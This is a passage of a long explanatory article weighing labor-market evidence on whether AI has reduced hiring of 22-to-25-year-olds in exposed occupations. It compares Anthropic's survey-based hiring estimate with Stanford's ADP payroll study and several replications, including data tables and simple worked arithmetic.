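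Errors in recording occupations are more relevant to this group. Fujita and colleagues explain in their online appendix that the Census Bureau began to carry answers over from one interview to the next mainly because it had been recording occupations and industries inaccurately. Someone who has just started a job has no earlier description of it to carry over. If the survey records a clerk at a software company as a programmer, or the reverse, the new job may be counted in the wrong group. Random mistakes of this kind tend to make a real difference between the groups look smaller, so they are a reason to distrust the estimate but also to think the true fall could be larger.

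The survey also follows addresses rather than people. A graduate who moves to another city for a first programming job drops out of the sample, so the survey misses the new job. Young people move often, and probably more often for a professional job than for one in a local restaurant. These missed hires lower measured hiring into exposed occupations, but they would produce a decline only if moving for work had become more common since 2022.

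### The comparison with workers over 25

The best check in the study is that workers over 25 show no such decline. A change in how the survey recorded occupations, or a collapse in demand for everyone in exposed occupations, should have affected older workers too. The sample also includes far more people over 25, so a decline of similar size among them would have been easier to see.

The check is less useful for ruling out an ordinary slowdown, because employers cut back on young recruits first. Forsythe (2022) compared American states using the same survey and found that as unemployment rises, hiring falls much faster for young workers than for experienced ones. Neither the mix of industries and occupations with openings nor young people's willingness to work explained the difference. Forsythe argues that when jobs are scarce, firms can get more experienced applicants and choose them over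 beginners. Créchet, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Why don't Firms Hire Young Workers during Recessions?*, rebuilt the dataset and reproduced the main results.

A general slowdown would not by itself explain why young people kept starting unexposed jobs at the same rate. A slowdown confined to office and technology work would explain why hiring fell in exposed occupations and why it fell there mainly for the young. High interest rates, among other things, could cause such a slowdown. The comparison with workers over 25 makes a fault in the data less likely, but it can't distinguish the effect of AI from a downturn in the industries that use AI most.

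Other economists have also found weaker hiring among exposed workers of all ages. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, combined the CPS with exposure scores and data on how often job advertisements ask for AI skills. After language models arrived, workers who ranked high on both measures saw larger declines than other workers in their chances of finding a job when unemployed and of switching jobs when employed. Their chances of losing a job changed little relative to other groups. By July 2026, there were signs that their job finding and job switching had begun to recover.

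These results do not directly contradict Massenkoff and McCrory's, because the two studies measure different things. In Ahn and Carollo's data, a former programmer who takes longer to find any job lowers the job-finding rate of exposed workers. Massenkoff and McCrory counted starts in exposed occupations, whatever the person had done before. But if hiring weakened for exposed workers in general, the contrast between young and old may be less sharp than the March study suggests. It would also make some slowdown in exposed occupations more believable.

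### Later estimates

Anthropic has not replaced the 14% with a newer figure. Lichtenberg's account of McCrory's July 2026 essay gives no new percentage for the slowdown in youth hiring. The essay suggests that the decline continued after the study came out, but it doesn't show whether more data made the estimate firmer.

The closest thing to an independent replication is part of Meng and Chen's November 2026 study. They also matched people aged 22 to 25 across successive months of the CPS and measured how many went from having no job to having one in a highly exposed occupation. About 2.7% did so each month in the first ten months of 2022. They then compared the change since 2022 with the change among people aged 30 to 49, using transitions that began between July 2025 and August 2026. Young people's entry rate had risen by 1% relative to the older group's, with a 95% confidence interval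 from a 28% fall to a 31% rise.

Meng and Chen did not find the decline, but their result is only weak evidence against it, because falls of 14% and 25% both lie well inside the interval. They also asked a somewhat different question. They defined exposure by what AI could do in theory, took the top fifth of occupations, and counted only people who had not been working. They compared young people with older ones entering the same occupations, while Massenkoff and McCrory compared exposed with unexposed occupations. If entry into exposed jobs had weakened at every age, as Ahn and Carollo's results suggest it might have, Meng and Chen's comparison would have subtracted out the decline.

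Meng and Chen also looked at young people who moved from less exposed jobs into highly exposed ones. The rate of these moves fell by about 6% relative to older workers, again with a margin of error much larger than the change. They chose these hiring comparisons after seeing their main results and describe them as exploratory.

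## Why did unemployment not rise if hiring slowed?

Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment, which was their main test. This is consistent with the fall in job starts because they sorted unemployed people by the last job they held. Someone who wanted to become a programmer and never got hired doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

### The unemployment test

Massenkoff and McCrory used the CPS to track unemployment from 2016 onward in the same exposed and unexposed groups they compared for hiring. Since the pandemic, the two groups' unemployment rates have moved largely together. The exposed group's rate rose slightly relative to the unexposed group's after ChatGPT's release, but the increase was too small to distinguish from zero.

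Anthropic's researchers roughly estimate that their test could have detected a relative rise in unemployment of about one percentage point. About 3% of exposed workers were unemployed, so a white-collar version of the Great Recession, in which that rate doubled to 6%, would have been easy to see. Mass layoffs would have been easy to see too. If employers dismissed the most exposed tenth of the workforce, who make up two fifths of the exposed quarter, unemployment in that quarter would rise from 3% to 43%, and the national rate would rise from 4% to 13%.

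Slower hiring of young workers is much harder to detect in the unemployment rate of all exposed workers. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of that group, their unemployment rate would have to rise by more than 12 percentage points to raise the whole group's rate by one percentage point. Their actual share is probably smaller than 8%, since exposed workers tend to be older.

Massenkoff and McCrory therefore repeated the test for 22-to-25-year-olds alone and found that the unemployment rate of those in exposed occupations was flat, though estimates from a smaller group are less precise. Meng and Chen ran a similar test, which they had planned before making any estimates, on data up to September 2026. They compared the change in unemployment among young exposed workers with the change among other young workers, then subtracted the same difference for people aged 30 to 49. Using Anthropic's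 exposure scores, they estimated a fall of 0.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of about 1.3 points to a rise of about 1.1, so a rise or fall of a full point for young people in these occupations is still possible.

Massenkoff and McCrory also varied the definition of "exposed", from the top half of workers to the top 5%. At every cutoff, unemployment among exposed workers was flat or falling relative to the others. They also found no clear effect when they replaced the survey answers with Labor Department data on people claiming unemployment insurance.

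Ahn and Carollo did find a rise. They sorted workers by the share of their tasks that AI could in theory speed up. In the top group, where that share is at least 75%, unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points after language models arrived, compared with 0.6 points in the next group and 0.4 in the two lowest. Slower job finding accounted for most of the difference.

The top group contains only 4% of the labor force. Averaging it with the next group, to cover roughly a quarter of all workers, reduces the extra unemployment to about a third of a percentage point, which Massenkoff and McCrory's main test would miss. Their 5% cutoff should have come closer to detecting it, but it didn't. The two studies use different exposure scores, and Ahn and Carollo's data run later, to May 2026. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

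All these tests measure whether unemployment rose *more* among exposed workers, so they don't detect a rise that everyone shares, and there has been one. *Class of 2026*, an analysis by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that unemployment had risen over three years among both young graduates and young people without degrees. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, also reports that unemployment is rising in the most exposed occupations, but no faster than in the least exposed.

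### How slower hiring can escape the test

Atkinson and Yamco considered the problem with recorded occupations so serious that they did not sort unemployed people by AI exposure. They give the example of a computer science graduate who never finds a programming job because employers have adopted AI. The survey records this graduate's occupation as whatever job they last held.

That last job could easily be in a bar or a restaurant kitchen, and bartenders and cooks are in Massenkoff and McCrory's unexposed group. If it was, the graduate's unemployment raises the rate in the comparison group, which makes exposed workers look better off than they otherwise would. The error can therefore push the estimate in the wrong direction as well as make it less precise.

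A graduate who has never had a job has no occupation on record and so drops out of the comparison. In Ahn and Carollo's data, about 10% of unemployed people had no usable occupation. After Ahn and Carollo filled in occupations from the same people's other interviews, about 5% still had none, nearly all of them new to the labor force. This group accounted for about 0.2 points of the 0.7-point rise in national unemployment between November 2022 and May 2026.

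So more than a quarter of the rise was among people whom an occupation-based test can't classify. Nobody knows how many of them were hoping for exposed jobs. Ahn and Carollo gave them the average exposure scores of people with similar demographics and education who had worked in only one month of the survey. Much of the extra unemployment then fell in the least exposed group, where the rise went from 0.4 to 0.9 points. But this method relies on the short-lived jobs that similar people have held, which may be a poor guide to the jobs new graduates were seeking.

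Other people stop looking, or never start. Anthropic gives this as a second reason why slower hiring might not show up as unemployment.

The numbers are also small to begin with. Entry into exposed occupations fell by about five starts a month for every thousand young people. If each person who missed out needed two extra months to find something else, the number of additional job seekers at any one time would be

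$$5 \text{ per month} \times 2 \text{ months} = 10 \text{ per thousand}$$

or one percentage point of the age group. The two months are invented, but the result shows the scale. A young person would certainly notice the longer search. In the national unemployment rate it would add less than a tenth of a point.

### Layoffs or missing newcomers?

Atkinson and Yamco avoided the problem by following people as they moved between employment, unemployment and being out of the labor force. They compared ages 20 to 24 with ages 25 to 55, and sorted occupations by theoretical AI exposure into three groups with equal employment. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the employment share of young workers in the most exposed group fell from 16.4% to 15.5%. In the other five combinations of age and exposure, employment rose or held roughly steady.

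A decline like this could come from more people losing their jobs, unemployed people taking longer to find one, or fewer newcomers. Atkinson and Yamco found no increase in young exposed workers going from employment to unemployment, and no pattern by exposure in either age group. Job finding among the unemployed had fallen in all six groups, and the rate for the young, most exposed group moved much like the others.

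Among young people entering the labor force, the share going straight into the least exposed jobs held steady, while the shares going into more exposed jobs fell. This calculation treats all other entrants as unemployed, so the share who started out looking for work must have risen. Some of the hiring slowdown therefore did add to unemployment, but not to the unemployment counted under exposed occupations.

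Even so, the national effect is very small. People aged 20 to 24 are about 9% of the labor force, so a 0.9-point decline among them is a little under 0.1 points nationally. Atkinson and Yamco give 0.1 points as the most the decline could have added to the national unemployment rate, if every lost job had meant one more unemployed person. The newcomers whom Ahn and Carollo could not classify added twice that, so the whole effect could be hidden among them.

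Meng and Chen also found no sign of layoffs in monthly flows. They looked at 22-to-25-year-olds working in the most exposed fifth of occupations, by theoretical exposure, and at what they were doing a month later. The figures below show the change from the first ten months of 2022 to July 2025 through August 2026, relative to the change among workers aged 30 to 49.

| Situation a month later | Monthly rate in 2022 | Relative change (points) | Standard error (points) |
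|---|---|---|---|
| In a less exposed occupation | 5.5% | +0.9 | 0.6 |
| Unemployed | 1.1% | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Outside the labor force | 3.9% | −0.5 | 0.6 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, and Meng and Chen chose the comparisons after seeing their main results. The unemployment figure is the most precise of the three and is almost exactly zero.

The best place to look for layoffs is unemployment insurance claims, which people file after losing a job. Hyman and colleagues at the California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, obtained the state's claims up to May 2026. Claimants pick their previous occupation from a list, so the researchers could sort claims by exposure to AI. They found no surge statewide. The most exposed occupations produced 30.3% of claims in 2023 to 2025, compared with 27.8% in 2017 to 2019, before the pandemic, and the increase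 was not statistically significant.

Claims did rise for some groups within the state. Among bachelor's degree holders in highly exposed occupations, monthly claims rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release. Hyman and colleagues conclude that firms' headcounts shrank because of layoffs as well as slower hiring, particularly among educated workers and in technology.

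This is evidence against the idea that nobody is being dismissed, but the timing fits poorly with the decline in youth hiring. Claims peaked in mid-2023, before young people's entry into exposed occupations visibly weakened, and the average exposure of Bay Area claims began rising several months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies were then laying off staff they had hired during the pandemic. Hyman and colleagues point out that those layoffs are a weaker explanation for why claims stayed higher into 2026.

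Unemployment claims also did not rise disproportionately among young workers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many young workers haven't been employed long enough to qualify for benefits, and people who have never been hired can't file a claim. The data do seem sensitive enough to detect layoffs of established workers. Hyman and colleagues checked claims from six employers that announced layoffs and attributed them to AI, with the cuts taking place between March 2024 and April 2025. Claims from these firms had averaged around 100 a week and rose sharply in the week of the layoffs. About 58% of the affected employees filed within ten weeks.

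### Recent graduates in the summer of 2026

Fairlie and Wu took a more direct approach to studying people who have never had an exposed job. In their main comparisons, they ignored occupation and looked at everyone aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who was no longer enrolled in school. Their CPS data ran through August 2026. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates enter the job market and unemployment in this group is usually almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They also thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI to make an effect on graduates visible.

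Unemployment among young graduates rose in June and began to fall in July and August, much as it does every year. It didn't spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. A broader rate, which adds the "sidelined unemployed" who want a job but don't meet the official definition of unemployment, didn't rise significantly either. It should have risen if large numbers of graduates had stopped searching but still wanted work.

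Young people without degrees are an imperfect comparison group because their situation has been changing too. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, an analysis from Indiana University, attributes graduates' shrinking unemployment advantage mainly to a long-term shift in labor force participation among young people who didn't go to college. If more of them leave the labor force instead of looking for work, their unemployment rate falls and graduates look worse by comparison. Fairlie and Wu still found no significant rise in young graduates' relative unemployment, and their second comparison group, older graduates, doesn't have this problem.

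The larger difficulty is the choice of base years. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years because the pandemic had distorted earlier data and because nobody agrees on when AI use became widespread. But Massenkoff and McCrory's hiring rates diverged in 2024, so the baseline includes two summers, 2024 and 2025, when graduates may already have been having trouble. The comparison is therefore good evidence that 2026 didn't bring a sudden break, but weaker evidence about a slow deterioration that began two years earlier.

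It also averages over all graduates, including future nurses and teachers. Fairlie and Wu tested whether unemployment in 2026 varied with the AI exposure of occupations and with how easily people could do the work remotely, and they report some evidence of a link with remote work. That test also has to use occupations, so it has the same problem with people who have never had a relevant job.

### Staying put, taking another job or going back to school

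Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different jobs, or returned to school.

The strongest case is that the young people who weren't hired into exposed jobs took other jobs. Using Anthropic's scores, Meng and Chen found that the number of 22-to-25-year-olds working in the most exposed fifth of occupations was only about 1% higher in July 2025 to September 2026 than in the first ten months of 2022, while the number in all other occupations was about 8% higher. The age group also grew, and the share of it with a job stayed nearly the same, going from 72.3% to 72.0%. If most of those who weren't hired had ended up without work, that share should have dropped by more, unless something else was pushing it up.

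Young people who missed out on exposed jobs don't seem to have taken unexposed ones, such as cooking or repair work. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which young people started unexposed jobs stayed at about 2% a month. If all of those who missed out had taken such jobs, the rate would have risen toward 2.5%. The remaining possibility is that they went into the large middle group of occupations, which have some exposure but not enough to reach the top quarter. The study gives no hiring rate for that group.

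Atkinson and Yamco's figures complicate this, because the share of young newcomers going straight into moderately exposed jobs had also fallen. One possible explanation for both findings is that newcomers now search for longer and then settle for something else. The monthly employment share would barely change, but newcomers would lose weeks to searching and perhaps end up in worse jobs.

It is hard to say how much worse graduates' jobs have become. The New York Fed put the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't usually require a degree at about 42% in the second quarter of 2026. According to EPI, this share had risen only slightly in three years, so graduates have not moved in large numbers into work below their qualifications. But this measure would miss someone who trained as a programmer and now teaches mathematics, because both are graduate jobs.

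Some of the fall is probably young workers staying in the jobs they have. Massenkoff and McCrory's count of job starts includes moves from one job to another, so a 24-year-old who decides not to risk a move lowers the rate without being out of work. Ahn and Carollo found that job switching overall began to recover in the second half of 2025, but that it kept falling among the most exposed workers. Their figures cover all ages, however. The only estimate for young people alone is Meng and Chen's, which shows a slight fall in moves into exposed occupations but is imprecise.

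There is little evidence on how many young people enrolled in school instead of looking for work. Fairlie and Wu excluded anyone still enrolled, so a graduate who responded to a bad market by starting a master's degree isn't in their data. Meng and Chen had no consistent record of enrollment for the full age group. The nearly constant employment share suggests that any extra enrollment was modest, or that the new students also worked. *All Quiet on the AI Front*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, used five measures of exposure to look for people leaving the labor force and found no clear sign of disruption. But it analyzed people by occupation, so it offers little evidence about students who never had one.

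A person's field of study would be a better guide to their exposure than their last job. Massenkoff and McCrory proposed following graduates with qualifications in exposed fields as a next step. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) set out a way to do this in *Graduating Into Disruption*. They score each college major by the occupations its graduates entered before language models could have influenced the choice, and then compare employment, earnings, job switching and time to first job. A computer science graduate who spends six months looking for work would then count as exposed from graduation, even if their only recorded job is in a bar.

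## Does the Stanford payroll study show the same thing?

The Stanford study found the same pattern in payroll records, a different and larger source of data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimate that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations in June 2026 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Hiring of young workers into exposed jobs had slowed, but they were not leaving those jobs at a higher rate.

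"Canaries in the Coal Mine?", by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, is named after the birds that miners took underground because gas would affect them before it affected people. The study's payroll records include so many young workers that chance affects its results much less than it affects Anthropic's estimate. The main weakness is that the gap is several times larger in these records than in a national survey covering the same years.

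### Whose pay records they are

ADP handles payroll for companies that employ more than 26 million people in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used only companies with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a company switching to ADP would not look like a burst of hiring. They also included only full-time workers under 70. These restrictions left between 3.5 and 5 million people a month.

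In the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) counted between 250,000 and 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month. The CPS, which Massenkoff and McCrory used, reached at most 51,000 employed people of all ages. Only 23 to 48 of them, depending on the month, were software developers aged 22 to 25.

ADP's researchers match more than 7,000 standard job titles to official occupation codes. About 30% of the records have no job title. Earlier versions of the study dropped those workers, but the August 2026 version uses, where possible, the occupation recorded for the same worker in another month. With these occupations filled in, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 12% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. Without them, it was 8% lower.

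Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into fifths using the β ratings of what a language model could do in theory. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers, receptionists and chief executives. Sales managers, lawyers and graphic designers are in the next fifth down, nurses and truck drivers in the middle one, and warehouse laborers, cleaners and dishwashers in the lowest. The five groups cover every occupation, whereas Massenkoff and McCrory left out the 45% of workers between their two extremes. The study splits workers into six age bands: 22 to 25, 26 to 30, 31 to 34, 35 to 40, 41 to 49, and 50 and over.

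Outside researchers can't rerun the analysis because the pay records are confidential, but they can follow the results on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which the lab updates every month.

### 13%, 16% and 19% are not one series

The study has had three headline figures in a year, and anyone who reads them in order will see a steady deterioration.

| Version | Data up to | Headline decline | Method |
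|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Comparison within companies |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Comparison within companies |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Simple comparison of growth |

The method changed between the last two versions. By the same simple comparison at both dates, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025 and grew to 19% over the following 11 months. The gap still clearly widened, but more slowly than it appears from the headlines.

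The within-company method asks whether young people in exposed jobs lost ground to young people in unexposed jobs at the same employer. With the symbols changed to avoid confusion with the β ratings, the model is

$$\log E[y_{fqt}] = a_{fq} + b_{ft} + g_{qt}$$

Here $y_{fqt}$ is the number of young workers that company $f$ employs in exposure group $q$ in month $t$. The term $a_{fq}$ is the company's usual number in that group, and $b_{ft}$ captures whatever affects the whole company that month, such as a lost contract or a hiring freeze. The term $g_{qt}$ is the remaining change in the exposed group relative to the least exposed one. If a bank cuts its young call center staff and its young cleaners by 10% each, $b_{ft}$ accounts for both cuts. If it cuts only the call center staff, the difference counts toward $g_{qt}$.

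The within-company method keeps a slump at companies with many exposed workers from distorting the estimate, as it could in the simple comparison. But it also removes part of any AI effect that makes a whole company hire less.

The 2025 percentages also look slightly too high. The November version reports a decline of 15 log points, a unit close to a percentage for small changes. That decline leaves $e^{-0.15}$, or 86%, of the original number, which is a fall of 14%. The published 16% matches the rise needed to undo that fall ($e^{0.15} \approx 1.16$). Similarly, the August 2025 estimate for the most exposed fifth was a decline of 11.7 log points, which is a fall of 11%.

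The within-company estimates have since become less stable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran the August 2025 model on the new data, using the same rules for which companies to include. For the most exposed fifth, the decline shrank to 5.3 log points and was no longer statistically significant. For the next fifth, it was 12.8 log points, slightly more than before, and significant. With looser rules that let in more companies, the declines were about 7 and 11 log points, both significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the instability mainly to their improved matching of job titles and their treatment of missing ones.

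The headline figure rose from 13% to 19%, while the nearest successor to the original estimate fell by more than half. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in their summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that this raises fair questions about how much of the pattern AI caused and how far it applies outside ADP's data. They now prefer the simple comparison because it needs no modeling choices. That comparison is a reasonable way to describe what happened, but it lacks the modeling that made the earlier figures more than descriptive.

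Anthropic's study came out in March 2026, between the second and third versions of the Stanford paper, and reports the Stanford result as a 6 to 16% fall in employment. The two ends of that range come from different comparisons, not from a margin of error. Massenkoff and McCrory explain in a footnote that the 6% assumes employment would otherwise have stayed flat. It is the drop in the number of young workers in the most exposed occupations between late 2022 and September 2025. The 16% is the within-company estimate, which compares these young workers with workers in other occupations at the same employer. Anthropic's own 14% falls within the range, but that isn't evidence that the studies agree, because the 14% measures hiring and the other two figures measure employment.

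### What happened to employment and pay

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The 19% shortfall follows from those two numbers:

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

Almost half of the 21-point gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The number of young people in exposed jobs fell by roughly one in nine, so reading the 19% as a loss of one in five overstates the fall.

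Before the decline, about 57% of the young workers in the sample were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Their employment in those occupations then fell 11%, which lowered the age group's total employment by about six percentage points. Growth in other occupations added back about four points, leaving the total down 1.9%. Employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% for workers aged 35 to 40.

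The decline was broad, but employment of young workers still rose in about 30% of the occupations in the most exposed fifth, compared with about 60% in the least exposed fifth.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths separately for each age band, giving larger occupations more weight.

| Age | Growth in most exposed fifth relative to least exposed (points) | Standard error (points) |
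|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | −19.3 | 3.3 |
| 26 to 30 | −7.4 | 2.8 |
| 31 to 34 | −3.0 | 2.8 |
| 35 to 40 | −3.2 | 2.6 |
| 41 to 49 | +1.7 | 2.4 |
| 50 and over | −1.7 | 2.3 |

The estimate for the youngest group is almost six times its standard error, whereas Anthropic's hiring estimate is barely twice its own. The Stanford study also found a smaller decline among people aged 26 to 30, but it was not significant in a second sample of companies that ADP has followed since 2018. There was no apparent decline among people over 30. Massenkoff and McCrory compared 22-to-25-year-olds with everyone over 25, so a modest decline among people in their late twenties could have gone undetected in that much larger group.

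For all ages combined, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. Growth has since been weaker. In a monthly update for ADP Research, the company's research arm, Richardson reported that employment in highly exposed occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to June 2026, while employment in the least exposed grew by 0.6%.

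Base salaries, adjusted for inflation, hardly moved and followed similar paths whatever the worker's age or exposure to AI. Slower hiring can raise average pay simply because fewer low-paid beginners join, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and people who had just started. Among those who stayed, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, and this was true at every age. Among young people starting new jobs, pay had no obvious relationship with exposure. The records leave out bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations that are also the most exposed.

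Flat starting pay is also weak evidence that the fall in the job-start rate in Anthropic's study did not come from fewer young people looking for exposed jobs. A shortage of applicants should push starting pay up, but on average it did not rise. The evidence is weak because employers are slow to change pay.

### Fewer hires, and no more departures

Payroll records show hiring directly, because a new hire appears on a payroll that did not list them the month before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues added up hires and separations over 12 months and divided each total by the number of workers in the same age and exposure group a year earlier.

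By 2022 both rates had largely returned to their pre-pandemic levels. Since then both have fallen for every age group and exposure level, as one would expect when companies hire and dismiss few people. For young people, the drop in separations was no smaller in highly exposed jobs than in jobs with little exposure, so the gap opened in hiring. If companies had been replacing their young programmers and clerks with AI, separations in those jobs should have stayed steady or risen.

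This is the closest match between the two studies, since Massenkoff and McCrory also found fewer job starts without a clear rise in unemployment.

The timing matches less well. Massenkoff and McCrory's two hiring rates visibly diverged in 2024, but employment of young workers in the payroll data began to fall behind in early 2023. Hiring should slow before employment falls behind, so this is the reverse of the expected order. The stricter version of the Stanford analysis, which controls for other influences and dates the link with AI exposure to 2024, fits Anthropic's chart better. If that version is right, something other than AI probably caused the weakness in 2023.

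### How a fall in hiring becomes a fall in employment

A cut in hiring takes years to work through to employment. Suppose an occupation has 100 young workers, of whom 2% leave each month, and employers hire two people a month to replace them. Then hiring falls by 14%, to 1.72 a month on average, and the leaving rate stays at 2%. If $N$ is the number of young workers, then each month

$$N_{\text{next}} = 0.98\,N + 1.72$$

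| Time since the cut | Young workers |
|---|---|
| Start | 100 |
| 1 year | 97 |
| 2 years | 95 |
| 3 years | 93 |
| Eventually | 86 |

In the first month the occupation loses 2 people and gains 1.72. The monthly loss gets smaller as the occupation shrinks. At 86 workers, the 2% who leave each month equal the 1.72 who are hired, so employment stops falling. A lasting 14% cut in hiring therefore eventually cuts employment by 14%, but only half of that drop happens in the first three years.

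How fast employment falls depends on how quickly people leave. The true monthly rate of leaving is probably above 2% once those who turn 26 are counted. If 4% leave each month and employers normally hire four people to replace them, the same 14% cut in hiring reduces employment from 100 to 95 after one year and 89 after three.

An equal slowdown in hiring everywhere can open a gap in the payroll data between young workers' employment in exposed and unexposed jobs, because the young workforce in exposed jobs depends more on a steady supply of new recruits. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers first arrive at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains the whole result. They found a similar divergence in occupations where few workers have degrees and among workers aged 18 to 21, and in both cases exposed and unexposed jobs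 should differ less in their dependence on new recruits. They also found no meaningful change in how many people aged out of the group or switched to occupations with a different level of exposure.

A fall in separations partly offsets a fall in hiring. If hiring falls by 14% and the share of young workers leaving each month drops from 2% to 1.8%, an occupation that started with 100 young workers has about 98 after three years, compared with 93 if the share leaving had stayed at 2%. Separations did fall in the payroll data, so hiring must have slowed more than it appears from the employment figures alone.

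By the same arithmetic, a 19% shortfall between November 2022 and June 2026 would require hiring to fall by about a third if 2% of workers leave each month, or by a little under a quarter if 4% leave. Both figures are well above Anthropic's estimate of 14%, and only the lower one is within that estimate's margin of error, which runs from almost zero to about 28%. The two studies agree on the direction of the change and how it came about, but the payroll data suggest a considerably larger change.

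### How independent are the two studies?

Anthropic describes its hiring result as one that "echoes" the Stanford findings. The value of an echo depends on where the sound came from.

The two studies use separate employment records, so wrong answers in the household survey or missing job titles at ADP are unlikely to have produced both results.

The two studies sort occupations using overlapping data. Both use the β ratings, the Stanford study for its main results and the Anthropic study as one part of observed exposure. The Stanford study also uses Claude data from the Anthropic Economic Index to distinguish occupations where AI mostly automates work from those where it mostly assists. If the ratings or the data from Claude's users give a distorted picture of which jobs AI affects, both studies will share that distortion.

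Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly guarded against this by repeating their analysis with five other exposure measures, including one based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13% on each of the five. The result therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic's data or on one set of ratings from 2023.

Massenkoff and McCrory also took the 22-to-25 age group from the Stanford study, so their result can't confirm that the problem stops at 25.

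A larger limitation is that both studies compare much the same occupations over much the same years. Anything other than AI that made employers stop recruiting young office workers after 2022 would affect both results. Their agreement therefore makes it more likely that the slowdown happened, but provides very little evidence about the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their own findings descriptive. They note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that exposed and unexposed jobs were already following different trends around the pandemic.

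### ADP compared with the rest of the country

Compared with the American economy, the sample of ADP customers has too many manufacturers and wholesalers, too few shops, hotels and restaurants, and hardly any companies with fewer than ten employees. It also has too many exposed jobs. In 2022, 66% of the young women and 51% of the young men in the ADP sample worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, compared with 41% and 34% in the American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's large annual household survey.

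Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the ACS because the CPS has too few young people in each occupation. Its employment estimates for a single occupation and age group often change by 20% or more from one month to the next. The latest ACS data were for 2024, so they compared employment growth from 2022 to 2024 in the ADP and ACS data. In the ADP data, employment of young workers grew by 13.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the ACS, it grew by 2.2 points less, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more.

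By 2024, the gap in the ACS, the best national survey, was one sixth the size of the gap in the ADP data and could have been due to chance. Limiting the ACS to full-time employees, to match ADP more closely, made almost no difference. Splitting the data by industry was more informative.

| Industry | Gap in ADP (points) | Gap in ACS (points) | 95% interval in ACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
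| Trade, transportation and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 | −14.2 to +4.3 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 | −14.1 to +11.1 |
| Goods-producing | −3.7 | +5.7 | −2.3 to +13.6 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |

The ADP and ACS data agree almost exactly in professional, information and financial services, where much programming and office work is done, but they contradict each other in education, health care and government. According to the ACS, young people's employment in those three industries grew by about 13% in the most exposed occupations and fell by about 12% in the least exposed. A young person who would once have worked in a bank's back office may now be doing similar work for a hospital. ADP's sample includes relatively few employers in these industries, so it would record only the loss at the bank.

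Part of the contradiction may come from the ACS itself. In 2024 the Census Bureau changed its population estimates, mainly to improve its count of immigrants, and this altered how much weight each respondent gets. It reduced the weight of young workers more in unexposed occupations than in exposed ones. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weighting them, the overall ACS gap grew from 2.2 to 4.7 points, and the surprising figure for education, health care and government shrank by more than half.

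ADP's mix of industries also matters, because 34% of the young workers in its sample are in professional, information and financial services, compared with 22% nationally. Averaging the industry gaps from the simple count of ACS respondents using ADP's industry shares gives a gap of about 7 points. This rough calculation suggests that the weights and the industry mix together could explain about half of the difference between the two sources. The rest must come from something else about ADP's customers, such as their size or the fact that all of them survived for more than five years.

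Anthropic's estimate is closer to the national survey than to ADP. The invented hiring rates that reproduced the 14% average earlier had no decline in 2023 and a 17% decline in 2024. If 2% of workers again leave each month, those rates would have made average employment in 2024 about 2% lower, close to the 2.2 points in the ACS. Neither number is precise enough for the match to mean much, but a hiring slowdown of the size Massenkoff and McCrory reported would not have produced a 13-point gap by then.

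The gap in ADP's data has kept growing since 2024 and reached about 20 points by the middle of 2026. National evidence for that period comes mostly from the CPS, which Meng and Chen used to estimate that young people's employment fell by about 7% using Anthropic's exposure scores and 12% using theoretical ones. Those estimates use a different comparison and have wide margins of error. They are smaller than ADP's gap but larger than the ACS gap for 2024, and the increase since 2024 is what we would expect if the decline is real and continuing.

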